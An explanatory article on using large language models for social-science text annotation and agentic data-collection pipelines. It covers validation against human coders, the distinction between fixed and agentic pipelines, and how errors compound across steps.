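# Agentic LLM pipelines for labelling and data collection, and how their validation differs from that of single-pass annotation

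## Labelling text with one model call, and what its validation assumes

In text annotation, or coding, researchers turn documents into data. A political scientist who studies protest may start with a hundred thousand news items and need a yes or no label for each. Until recently, researchers paid people to read the texts or trained a special-purpose classifier on thousands of examples that people had already labelled. Since 2023, many have used large language models (LLMs) instead, at first sending one text in each request. In newer, agentic pipelines, the model's own outputs determine some of the next steps, such as what to search for on the web or when to stop. Researchers usually check both kinds of system by comparing a sample of the output with human coders' answers. This check was developed for labelling with one request per text, where its assumptions mostly hold.

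### From a text to a label

An LLM is a statistical model of text. For any passage it computes a probability for each possible next token, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the computation. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, present this to social scientists as an enormous logistic regression. The model condenses the passage into a list of numbers h, holds a list of weights w_i for every token t_i in its vocabulary, and computes

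P(next token = t_i | passage) = exp(w_i · h) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h).

If the passage ends with an instruction to classify a text as "specific" or "vague", those two words should have most of the probability, and the more likely one becomes the label. The formula gives only the probability of each word as a continuation, so whether the label is correct is an empirical question.

In single-pass annotation, the researcher puts a codebook and a fixed text into a prompt, which is the input the researcher gives the model. The model returns a label in one call, which completes the work on that unit (the post, news item or person being labelled). The codebook contains the definitions and rules for assigning labels. A codebook for protest data, for instance, needs a rule on whether a strike counts as a protest. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, prompt and reply together, that the model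 can process in one call. Anything outside it has no influence on the label.

Fang and colleagues describe an example from education research. A chatbot with a fixed list of questions asked university students to set a study goal for the week, and the researchers wanted to score how specific each goal was. One student wanted to catch up on geography reading, explained that this meant the book or a friend's notes, and planned to measure progress by pages written per day. Under the codebook, a goal scores 0 if it has no detail, 1 if it has some description but some terms are still vague, and 2 if every term is explained. The software sends the model a system prompt containing the role, the task and the scale, and a user prompt containing the whole conversation. In this example, the model replied with several paragraphs of commentary and a score of 1. To get a number for a data table, the researcher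 can attach a schema that restricts the reply to an integer from 0 to 2 and a field for the reasoning.

With that basic prompt, the model matched the experts' score on three of ten conversations and scored the other seven exactly one point too high. The prompt had given the scale without saying what each score required. In one of the seven, the model's stated reason was that the goal was "specific, measurable, and actionable", which are three different qualities. After Fang and colleagues revised the prompt, agreement rose from 0.222 to 0.894 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

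### Scoring the labels against human coders

Nobody would have noticed the seven inflated scores without the experts' own scores. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) sets out a procedure that later guides largely repeat. At least two subject experts and the model label the same texts from the same codebook. The experts' labels are treated as correct and are called reference labels. The researcher compares the labels on part of the sample, rewrites unclear instructions, and tests the final version on texts not used in the rewriting. Pangakis and colleagues suggest labelling 250 to 1,250 randomly chosen texts, and more if the category is very rare.

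Suppose a coder and a model both label 200 news items for whether they report a protest, with this result:

| | Coder: protest | Coder: no protest |
|---|---|---|
| Model: protest | 30 | 10 |
| Model: no protest | 10 | 150 |

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model and the coder agree, (30 + 150) / 200 = 0.90. Precision is the share of the model's positives that the coder also labels positive, 30 / 40 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the coder's positives that the model also labels positive, again 30 / 40 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75.

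Cohen's kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. The coder and the model each label 20% of the texts "protest". If both chose labels at random at that rate, they would both choose "protest" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the texts and "no protest" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so they would agree on 68%. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that is possible above it: (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. It is lower than accuracy because 150 of the 180 agreements are on texts without a protest, and a labeller who seldom answers "protest" gets most of those right without reading them.

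The gap widens as the category gets rarer, which makes accuracy on its own nearly uninformative for rare categories. If there are still 20 disagreements, but only 5 texts are positive for both and 175 are negative for both, accuracy stays at 0.90 while kappa falls to 0.28 and precision to 0.33. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same effect among human coders. In four political science datasets with fewer than 14% positive texts, their coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle several coders and missing labels, stayed below 0.45.

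All these scores measure how many errors there are, but not how they are distributed. In the 200 news items, the ten false alarms and ten misses cancel out, so the model finds 20% protest, as the coder did, although a quarter of its positives are wrong. If most of the false alarms had come from one country, a comparison between countries would have been distorted, even with the same accuracy. Statistical methods can correct such estimates using a suitably drawn hand-coded sample.

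### How well it works now

The first results, from 2023, conflicted, and they came from models that are now outdated. Gilardi and colleagues reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers on several annotation tasks, but Reiss found poor performance and advised caution. Pangakis and colleagues then ran GPT-4 on 27 tasks from published social science and got a median accuracy of 0.850 and a median F1 of 0.707, but on nine of the tasks either precision or recall was below 0.5.

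Recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, at least when everyone gets only the same instructions. Nakamura and colleagues drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave identical codebooks to 13 LLMs and three doctoral students. In the seven studies where the students agreed more with each other, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the students' average was 0.28, and the same twelve models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. Much of the models' disagreement with the students was on texts where the students also disagreed with each other. In the seven higher-agreement studies, the models' agreement with any one student was about 0.89 on texts where the other two students agreed, and 0.66 where those two disagreed.

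They also rewrote one study's loose codebook, after which the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the students had no training session and could not discuss hard cases, as a proper coding team would. Still, these results make it difficult to treat every mismatch with a human label as the model's mistake.

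Good agreement under one set-up does not mean another reasonable set-up would yield the same data. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model labelled tweets singly or in groups of six, whether it also gave a confidence figure, and whether the two questions were asked together and in which order. Repeating an identical run gave nearly the same labels (median kappa 0.91). Changing the design but not the model lowered the median to 0.76, and median agreement with the human majority was 0.54. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Some of the models were small and dated, and a careful researcher would have dropped a few after validation. Human coders'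 labels also shift when the questionnaire changes, but on these tweets only about half as much.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a prompt's clauses changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings of the same intended meaning, while swapping in synonyms made no significant difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes inter-prompt reliability, the agreement between labels from prompts that mean the same thing, as a routine measure of this effect, and recommends taking a majority vote over several such prompts.

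Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, compared the effect of changing a definition's substance with the effect of changing only its wording. Three models labelled the same texts under competing published definitions of a concept, and then under paraphrases of a single definition. Depending on the concept and model, changing the definition altered 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels on average, and paraphrasing it altered 1.4% to 22.2%. The 61.0% figure comes from one-sentence claims that lack the facts needed to apply a definition of fake news, so the results for assassination are a better guide. The two closest definitions of assassination differ over whether failed attempts count, and they produced different labels on 19.5% to 29.2% of the texts. Some sensitivity to the definition is welcome, because if the labels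 had not changed, the codebook would have had no influence on them.

There is also no best model to standardise on. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, compared six open-weight models on four political science tasks, and a different model scored highest on each. Average F1 differed by more than 0.15 between models. Telling Llama 3.1 to act as an expert political scientist, a technique many guides recommend, cut its F1 on one task from 0.57 to 0.23. Such differences can affect published results. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) summarises work by Yang and colleagues on fourteen published studies. Yang and colleagues found alphas of only 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models, and the choice of model sometimes reversed statistical significance. A validation score therefore applies only to one combination of model, prompt and codebook, and a researcher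 who changes any of the three needs a new score.

### What published studies test

For *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) collected 2,143 papers published in eight flagship journals between 2022 and September 2025. Only 27 of the papers used a prompted LLM to measure a social concept, and these 27 contained 50 separate measurement tasks. In 47 tasks the model annotated or coded data, and in three it stood in for survey respondents. Most of the resulting measurements were part of the paper's main analysis.

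Their yardstick is construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept that the researcher has in mind. Agreement with human coders is one kind of evidence for it. Desai and colleagues distinguish six kinds, which protest coding can illustrate:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example for protest labels |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Read a handful; see whether protests cluster in weeks of known unrest |
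| Convergent | Do they match an accepted measure of the same concept? | Compare with trained coders |
| Hypothesis | Do they behave as theory predicts? | Test whether protests follow food price rises, if theory expects it |
| Predictive | Do they track related outside quantities? | Compare with road closures |
| Discriminant | Do they pick up a neighbouring concept instead? | Check that concerts and football crowds get a "no" |
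| Content | Do they cover every part of the concept? | Check vigils and sit-ins as well as marches |

Eight tasks, from six papers, had no reported validation. Of the other 42 tasks, 28 had only one kind of validity evidence. The most common kind was convergent validity, reported for 39 tasks according to the review's text and 38 according to its chart.

The comparisons behind those counts were uneven. For 16 tasks, the researchers compared the LLM with another computational method, either instead of human labels or alongside them, and most of the off-the-shelf tools among these methods had not been tested on the task in question. For six tasks, they did not report agreement between the human coders. One sample consisted of 50 posts out of 68,000. For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase but never defined it, so a high score there would mean agreement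 about an undefined concept. The 27 papers are a small sample of early adopters, but all of them passed peer review at leading journals.

### Six conditions for trusting the score

In practice, researchers check a model's labels by comparing a sample of them with reference labels. They then rely on the sample's score for thousands of units that no one coded by hand. This inference is sound under six conditions.

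1. The validation sample is a random draw from the units that the system will label.
2. The model and the human coder judge the same text.
3. The procedure that the researcher scores is the procedure that labels the remaining units, with the same model, prompt, codebook and settings.
4. The system labels each unit separately, so that an error on one unit has no bearing on the next.
5. The coders set the reference labels without seeing the system's output, and the system cannot reach those labels.
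6. The label is all that the system produces, so that checking the labels means checking everything it did.

These assumptions are fairly easy to meet when the model takes one text and returns one label, but single-pass studies still violate some of them.

Researchers often choose a convenient sample over a random one. A random sample may contain very few cases of a rare category, so Fang and colleagues advise a balanced sample, but balancing distorts the score. The model in the protest example finds 75% of the protests and wrongly flags 10 of the 160 other texts, or 6.25%. On 100 protests and 100 other texts, it would have a precision of about 0.92. In a corpus where one text in twenty reports a protest, its precision would be about 0.39. A researcher who knows the sampling rates can correct for this by weighting the results, but the unweighted figure is wrong for the corpus. In *What Does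 the Model See?*, Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026) used quotas to build a test set of 603 TikTok news videos. The quotas raised the share of videos about conflict to 33%, from 14% in the corpus, so the paper does not estimate prevalence in the corpus.

Their main subject is a mismatch between what the coder judges and what the model receives. Human coders had worked from the videos, while the six models got, in different runs, a transcript, the on-screen text, sampled frames with sound, or the video itself. A transcript contains no music, so no model can code music from it. On seven concepts that depend mostly on words, F1 averaged over categories ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 with extracted text and from 0.70 to 0.77 with video, and three of the six models did better with text. In such a design, a random sample would still give an unbiased estimate of how often the model's labels differ from the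 coders', but not of how often the model makes coding mistakes, because it may have applied the codebook correctly to a text that lacked the evidence. The best score also did not guarantee the best research result, since the input with the highest F1 came closest to the human-coded regression coefficients in only 17 of 42 comparisons.

Prompt tuning can also make the score misleading, though less obviously. A researcher who tries ten prompts on the same 200 texts and reports the best score has partly selected for luck, and the winning prompt will tend to do worse on the rest of the corpus. McLaren and colleagues recommend either leaving the test set untouched until every decision is final or giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged. Fang and colleagues would use 10–20% of the hand-coded texts for writing prompts, 40–60% for choosing between them and 20–30% for the final score.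 Even with these precautions, a commercial provider may change its model after the scoring without announcing it.

Researchers normally label each text in a separate call, which is expensive. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, put up to 1,000 tweets into a single prompt. Six of eight models lost less than two points of accuracy at batches of up to 100, which saved over 80% of the cost, but the accuracy of the other two collapsed at 250 and above. For several models, accuracy at sorting tweets by topic rose with batch size, perhaps because neighbouring tweets helped to mark the boundaries between categories. If so, a tweet's label depends on the others in its batch, which could make it more or less accurate. In *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), too, one text per call was not the most accurate choice in more than half of the configurations.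 Batching can also shift the results while accuracy stays stable. In the experiment by Reiter and colleagues, labelling tweets in groups of six lowered the measured share of offensive tweets by 5.9 percentage points.

Reference labels lose their independence when coders see the model's answer first. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 annotators. Those who saw LLM suggestions worked no faster but readily adopted them, and the model scored significantly higher against their labels. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that experts' agreement with the model averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. Coders are usually shown the model's labels to save time. The two annotators in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) tried coding blind, found that agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, and went back to correcting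 the model's visible labels. Fang and colleagues list a similar shortcut, in which a strong LLM drafts the reference labels and people verify them. Judging by these experiments, this will tend to inflate the score. It is harder to detect whether the model has already seen the reference labels, which can happen when a public dataset is included in its training data. Pangakis and colleagues therefore used only data from password-protected archives or directly from the original researchers.

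A single call usually returns only the label, but some researchers also request a reason or a confidence figure and use it to pick out doubtful cases. Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence tracked a model's agreement with its own repeated runs more closely than its agreement with human coders. Requesting the figure also changed the labels, raising the measured share of offensive tweets by 2.3 percentage points. An accuracy score for the labels does not measure the quality of the reasons or confidence figures, so researchers who rely on either have to test it separately.

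## What makes a pipeline agentic

In single-pass annotation, the researcher decides the whole procedure before the first model call. This does not work when nobody has collected the texts yet. To record the careers of several hundred government officials, for example, someone has to find the pages that mention each official, read them, notice which years are missing and search again. The researcher cannot specify the second search in advance because it depends on what the first one found.

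A pipeline is agentic when the model's own outputs decide at least some of the next steps. In a fixed pipeline, the researcher sets the steps in advance and every unit goes through them in the same order. Karjus (2026), in *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn*, makes the same distinction between a fixed flow of control and one that adapts to intermediate results. Others use the term more loosely. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who talk about "agents" assume that everyone shares their definition. He praises Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic for stating theirs, in which predefined patterns connect the model calls in "workflows", while "agents" direct their own process and use of tools.

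### The loop

The loop behind many such systems goes back to *ReAct* (2022), whose name joins "reason" and "act". The model first writes a few words of reasoning, for instance that it still lacks a date. It then writes a tool call, which is a request to outside software such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The software runs the request and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from the longer text. In notation close to that of *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), let c_t be the context at step t. The model writes a thought â_t and an action a_t, the software returns an observation o_t, and the next step starts from

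c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t, a_t, o_t).

The model still predicts tokens, as in a single call, but some of those tokens now start a search, and the result affects every later prediction. ReAct's possible actions when answering questions from Wikipedia are search[entity], which fetches a page; lookup[string], which finds a passage on that page; and finish[answer], which ends the run.

ReAct's written reasoning may matter less than its name suggests. On two tests with access to Wikipedia, ReAct beat a version that produced only actions, but was only competitive with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing but looks nothing up. A combination of the two did best. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later examined the method on tasks such as AlfWorld, a simulated household in text form. It attributed the method's success to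 worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, rather than to alternating between reasoning and acting. Both papers used models that are now several generations old. A system is still agentic if its outputs determine what happens next, whatever the reasoning contributes, but the critique is a reason not to treat a stated thought as the true explanation of the search that follows it.

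A loop that keeps everything in context soon fills the context window. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* that web searches on a single official can return over a million tokens. Their system compiles career histories, and it splits the work among model calls with different prompts. A Supervisor keeps a running summary and a list of gaps, and never processes the full web pages. A Searcher gets one instruction at a time, searches, opens pages, saves relevant passages in an Archive and returns a report. At the end, a Coder turns the collected material into rows of data. Information that is in neither the summary nor the Archive does not affect the result. Zhu (2026) tested the same design in the benchmark *PolitNuggets* and found that removing the Archive lowered F1 for finding career events by about 0.05.

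The Supervisor also decides when to stop. After each report, it must update the list of gaps and either issue one new instruction or finish. Every gap has a counter that goes up when a search aimed at it fails, and after the third failure the Supervisor stops pursuing that gap. It may finish when the remaining gaps are minor or when it has "sufficiently answered" the request, and the prompt lets the model judge which gaps are minor. The researcher sets only outer limits, such as a maximum number of steps.

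Models use this freedom differently. Zhu and colleagues gave several models the same prompts and limits. With Wikipedia excluded, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 22.4 searches per official and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 14.3, yet Grok ended up with a slightly higher number of useful pages (25.2 against 23.4).

### One official, step by step

Suppose a dataset is to include Tomas Verel, an invented official who was his country's deputy transport minister from 2014 to 2018. The codebook asks for every post he has held, with the organisation, title, start year and end year. A run might go like this:

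| Step | What happens | What the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reads the codebook and searches for Verel's name and ministry. It gets ten results. | The search terms and their language |
| 2 | It opens an archived ministry CV and a newspaper profile, and skips the other eight pages. | Which pages to read |
| 3 | The CV lists the ministry post and an undated job at a port authority. The profile describes a shipping executive called Tomas Verel. The model treats them as the same man. | Whether a page is about this unit |
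| 4 | It looks for the port authority's annual reports. One has Verel as director from 2009 to 2012, but a press release has him starting in 2010. The model goes with the annual report. | What to follow up, and which source to believe |
| 5 | It adds "director, port authority, 2009–2012" to its summary. The pages drop out of the context, and the 2010 date with them. | What to keep |
| 6 | No page covers 2012 to 2014. Two more searches fail, and the model ends the run. | When to stop |

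A single-pass system makes none of these choices. The pipeline does something like single-pass annotation only after step 6, in a final coding call. Even if that call applies the codebook perfectly, it may record someone else's shipping career as Verel's.

A pipeline also needs a rule for years about which the model finds nothing. Zhu and colleagues instruct the model to give a career history without gaps and to enter "Unemployed" for years without a job. A model that found nothing for 2012 to 2014 could therefore record a failed search as two years of unemployment. Afonso, Galiani and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research on a Loop*, have their agent record "not found after search" when it finds nothing, along with what it searched for.

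Zhu and colleagues also published the trace, or full record, of a real run on Erik Solheim, a former Norwegian environment minister. The run took 31 calls and 12 searches, which returned 156 results, and the system retrieved 14 documents. In the first round of searches, it used Norwegian and English and established his main posts. In the second, it looked for his spouses and for a job he held from 1985 to 1987. In the third, it used Norwegian queries about the part of Oslo where he grew up, and a newspaper fact box supplied the names of his first two schools.

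The run stopped there. It had missed eight of the 36 entries in the reference biography that Zhu and colleagues print, including a seat on a climate council and the leadership of a plastics foundation. They use these two posts to illustrate what an agent can find by following up on Solheim's job at the United Nations. Their argument that later searches must build on earlier ones is sound, but a model that can follow a lead may still stop before doing so.

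### Who exercises the judgment

Afonso and colleagues, who build economic datasets, sort the uses of LLMs in data construction into three tiers:

- **Tier I, classifier.** The researcher supplies the documents and the model returns labels or scores.
- **Tier II, multi-step pipeline.** The model may process several documents per unit, but the researcher specifies what it reads, in what order, and how to combine the information.
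- **Tier III, autonomous researcher.** The agent receives a codebook and a unit. It decides what to search for, which sources to consult, how to weigh conflicting information and how to code the result.

In this framework, a system's tier depends on the "locus of research judgment", meaning whether the researcher or the model decides where to look, what to trust and how to handle the unexpected. The tiers are cumulative, so a Tier III agent also classifies and extracts.

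Even in Tier III, the model does not decide everything. In Afonso and colleagues' proposed design, the codebook, the list of units and the ranking of source types are final before data collection begins. The agent then works through the units in separate runs and may not add variables or reinterpret the coding rules. Their example is a dataset of local governments' borrowing rules in 30 countries over 20 years, which makes 600 units. They argue that putting 600 questions to a commercial research tool would produce 600 differently structured memos, of which one might be based on the constitution and another on a statute.

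The figure accompanying the tiers assigns codebook design to the researcher, but in practice AI does some of that work too. When Afonso and colleagues applied their method to a database of tax breaks, a separate design agent turned the original 18-question guide into 22 fields with fixed answer categories.

Tier III is agentic by the definition above, and Tiers I and II mostly are not. The match is imperfect because Afonso and colleagues also consider whether the task includes finding the documents. A system that sends one preset query per country to a search engine and codes the top five pages finds its own documents, but the researcher has set every step. An agent working in a closed archive of court files chooses what to read, even though the documents have already been collected. For validation, control over the steps is the more useful criterion because it determines whether two units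 have gone through the same procedure.

### Techniques that look similar

The reasoning a model writes out in chain-of-thought prompting can change the label, but it adds no new evidence and cannot start another step, so labelling this way is still single-pass annotation.

One-shot retrieval does bring in evidence. Software fetches the passages most similar to a query, and the model answers from them. Zhu and colleagues describe data extraction with a formula that shows how this differs from an agentic search. Slightly simplified, it is

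value = f_code(g(f_ret(q, h)), B).

The function f_ret retrieves documents using a query q and the history h of the run so far, g condenses them into a text, and f_code applies the codebook B to that text. In single-pass annotation, the researcher supplies the text directly. One-shot retrieval has no history, so the initial query determines what the model reads. In an agentic pipeline, h contains the model's own earlier outputs. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an official named John Smith. A search for "John Smith government" is very unlikely to find him, but once a page shows that he was an assistant secretary at the Commerce Department, the model can write a much better query.

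In majority voting, several models label the same text and the most common label wins. *OLAF* (Imran and Zaman, 2026), a framework for annotation in software engineering, recommends majority voting when the models agree often enough. Otherwise, it recommends a statistical method that allows for each model's typical errors. Neither method affects what any model reads or does next.

Some voting schemes add an arbitration step, but they are better classed as fixed pipelines if a rule written by the researcher triggers it. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 research papers through annotation by several models, consensus and arbitration. If arbitration follows only when the models disagree, their outputs trigger an extra call, but no model judges what should happen next, and each paper can take only two routes.

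Calling the LLMs in a pipeline "agents" does not make the pipeline agentic. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025), for example, also uses a fixed pipeline. Several LLM "agents" each propose a code for a text, take turns revising their codes after reading one-sentence summaries of all earlier turns, and then each give a final code. Their outputs influence one another heavily, but the three phases come in the same order for every text, and no agent can look anything up or end the discussion.

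### Hard cases

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator that compares two chatbot answers and picks the better one. A model first answers questions about each text, such as whether running code might help assess it. Those replies determine which of three tools the system uses: a web fact-checker, a code interpreter or a maths checker. Each tool runs at most once per text, so a researcher could list all eight combinations in advance.

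This system only just meets the definition of agentic, because the model judges which steps would help and the system acts on that judgment. Inside the fact-checker, the model also decides how many searches each fact needs, up to a default limit of three. Findeis and colleagues also call their system agentic, but note that it has no long-range planning or memory management. Their first prototypes left more to the model and were too unreliable, at least with the models of the time.

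Even this small amount of choice makes a validation score harder to interpret. When the model selects no tool, the system falls back on an annotator without tools. It did so for 0.2% of the coding comparisons, 0.3% of the maths comparisons and 2.2% of the factual ones, but for 73.9% of a more general set, so a score on the general set mostly measures the fallback annotator. Whether the system meets the third condition, that the scored procedure also labels the remaining units, therefore depends on the mix of texts, even if the model, prompt and settings stay the same.

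A fixed coder followed by a fixed critic is easier to classify. The critic is a model call that reviews the coder's label and confirms, rejects or revises it. If it runs exactly once per unit, the pipeline is fixed, however often the critic changes the label. Imran and Zaman describe such a pipeline, in which a verifier model scores each label before a person reviews it. If the critic can instead send a label back until it approves the result, its output determines when the run ends, so the pipeline is agentic. This makes little practical difference with a limit of two rounds, but a large one if the critic can also request a web search, because different units' labels may then rest on different evidence.

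In the third case, an agent writes a script that sends each text to a model in a separate call. The agent may have made many decisions while writing it, including how to word the prompt and how to handle malformed replies. Once the script is final, however, the labelling is single-pass annotation, and the researcher can validate it as such.

This holds only if the agent stops intervening. If it inspects the first thousand labels, rewrites the prompt and continues, the later texts go through a different procedure from the earlier ones. If it revises the prompt while it can see the reference labels, it is tuning on the test sample, and the score will tend to be too high.

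### How much to delegate

Karjus favours an arrangement like the script, arguing that annotation is probably still best done through per-unit calls, which an agent can easily set up in a loop. Separate calls prevent the analysis of one unit from influencing later ones. Keeping units separate does not require limiting each to one call. The design of Afonso and colleagues also separates the units, although the agent may make dozens of calls for each.

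The main reason to delegate more is that single-pass annotation needs a text to annotate. In the datasets that Afonso and colleagues have in mind, each unit has to be researched separately, using sources scattered across laws and official reports in different languages. People have done this work, but at great expense. Zhu and colleagues cite a dataset on cabinet members' backgrounds that took more than 30 research assistants several years. Because updates are so expensive, some widely used datasets on political leaders have not been updated for a decade or more, and mid-level officials are largely absent from comparative data.

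An agentic run costs more than single-pass annotation but far less than human coding. Using Grok, Zhu and colleagues paid $0.15 to $0.18 per official in model fees for the full search, compared with $0.006 for coding a Wikipedia page in one pass. They estimated that a human coder would cost $6.25 per official, assuming someone had already found the biography.

Karjus adds that agents take over tedious chores and let a small team attempt work that used to need several specialists. In workshops, Karjus has an agent produce an entire draft paper during the lecture, including data collection, annotation and statistics, usually in under an hour. Karjus does not expect a highly selective journal to accept the result, and warns that polished prose can hide mistakes. To catch them, a research team still needs people who know enough programming, statistics and subject matter to reject a plausible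 but poorly supported value. Many researchers developed that judgment by labelling data themselves as students and junior staff, and agents now take over such work.

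## How errors pass from one stage to the next

The run on Erik Solheim took 31 model calls, and a mistake in any of them could have spoiled the calls that followed. Real pipelines only partly meet the assumptions behind a popular argument that long pipelines must be unreliable even if every step is good. The argument is that at 95% accuracy per step, the chance of getting ten steps right in a row is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and the chance for 31 steps is about 0.20.

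### The compounding argument

For a step accuracy p and a run of n steps, the formula is

P(all n steps right) = p^n.

A pipeline's accuracy can be estimated by raising the accuracy of a single step to the power of the number of steps. This assumes that the result is right only if every step is right, that each step has the same chance of error whatever happened at the others, and that no later step repairs an earlier mistake.

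In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use the formula to argue for a product of their company, Lyzr. They calculate that even at 99% accuracy per step, only 36.6% of 100-step workflows would finish without an error. They acknowledge that this assumes independent errors.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round and ask how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level s. The answer is

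H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, a step accuracy of 95% allows about 14 steps, 99% allows 69, and 99.9% allows 693. Small gains in step accuracy therefore allow much longer runs. Sinha and colleagues adopt the premises only for this illustration, and their experiments show that step accuracy is not constant.

### Steps that need not be right

When a model keeps a running total, one wrong addition makes every later total wrong unless something corrects it. Errors in data collection are less likely to carry through. In the invented run on Tomas Verel, the model could have misread the newspaper profile without harm if it had taken every date from the ministry's CV. A biography can also be partly right. The real run on Solheim was incomplete but still found most of the reference entries, so "success" for the whole run poorly describes what the researcher gets.

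A wrong step can even lead to the right value by luck. Let s be the chance that the search brings the right page, c₁ the chance that the final value is right when it does, and c₀ the chance that the value is right when the search has failed. Then

end-to-end accuracy = s·c₁ + (1 − s)·c₀.

A pipeline can produce the right label even when its search fails, but the compounding argument assumes that it never does (c₀ = 0). Suppose the variable is whether an official ever served in the army, and 20% of officials did. The search finds the right page 90% of the time (s = 0.9), and the label is correct 90% of the time when it does (c₁ = 0.9). If a failed search returns another official's page, that person's record matches the correct label 68% of the time, because most officials never served. End-to-end accuracy is then 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.68, or about 0.88.

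However, a page about the wrong person gives the right answer less often for officials who served, only one time in five, so accuracy for them is 0.83, compared with 0.89 for the rest. This is differential error, meaning that the error rate differs between groups that the analysis compares, and it can't be seen from the overall accuracy.

### Errors that fall on the same units

Suppose a search stage and a coding stage are each right on 90 of 100 units. Both are right on 90 units if they fail on the same ten, but on only 80 if their failures don't overlap. Independent errors would give 81, close to the bottom of that range. In general, if two stages have accuracies a and b, the share of units both get right lies between a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b. For ten stages that are each 95% accurate, the share that all ten get right can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the familiar figure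 of 60% assumes independent errors.

Dependence between stages helps when the same cases are hard at each stage, because joint accuracy is then higher than the product of the stages' separate accuracies. For example, an obscure official with a common name is probably hard both to find and to code. Dependence does harm when one error causes another, because a single error can then spoil a series of steps that would otherwise have been right.

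*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) provides some evidence that early errors lead to later ones, based on the mistakes in 1,122 failed agent runs. Faults in reasoning and planning made up 46% of the first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faults in actions, such as a bad tool call, made up 24% of the first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. The paper interprets most faulty actions as symptoms of an earlier misjudgment, but the pattern cannot prove which mistake caused which. LLM judges assigned the categories, and two judges agreed reasonably well (kappa 0.66 to 0.83).

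### A model's own mistakes in its context

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that can separate cause from coincidence. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model tested, which had 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

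A model's accuracy may fall over many turns because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

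Self-conditioning is the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. After a series of wrong totals, for example, another wrong total is a likely continuation of the text. Larger models were also affected. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, each with several hundred billion parameters or more, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free but less accurate when it contained errors.

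Earlier errors did not have this effect on "thinking" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 as before, even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is either because the training rewards correct answers over likely continuations or because the reasoning from earlier turns is deleted from the context, but they could not tell which.

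Keeping only the most recent turns in the context also helped Gemma3 12B stay accurate for longer. This suits a running total, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It suits a search less well, because dropping the pages already read also drops any evidence in them against the model's current conclusion. Telling the models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma3 models at first but filled the context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models often made mistakes in the recheck itself.

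An addition exercise differs greatly from web research, so Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. These estimates are rough because they rely on descriptions of loops and repeated mistakes, which can have other causes.

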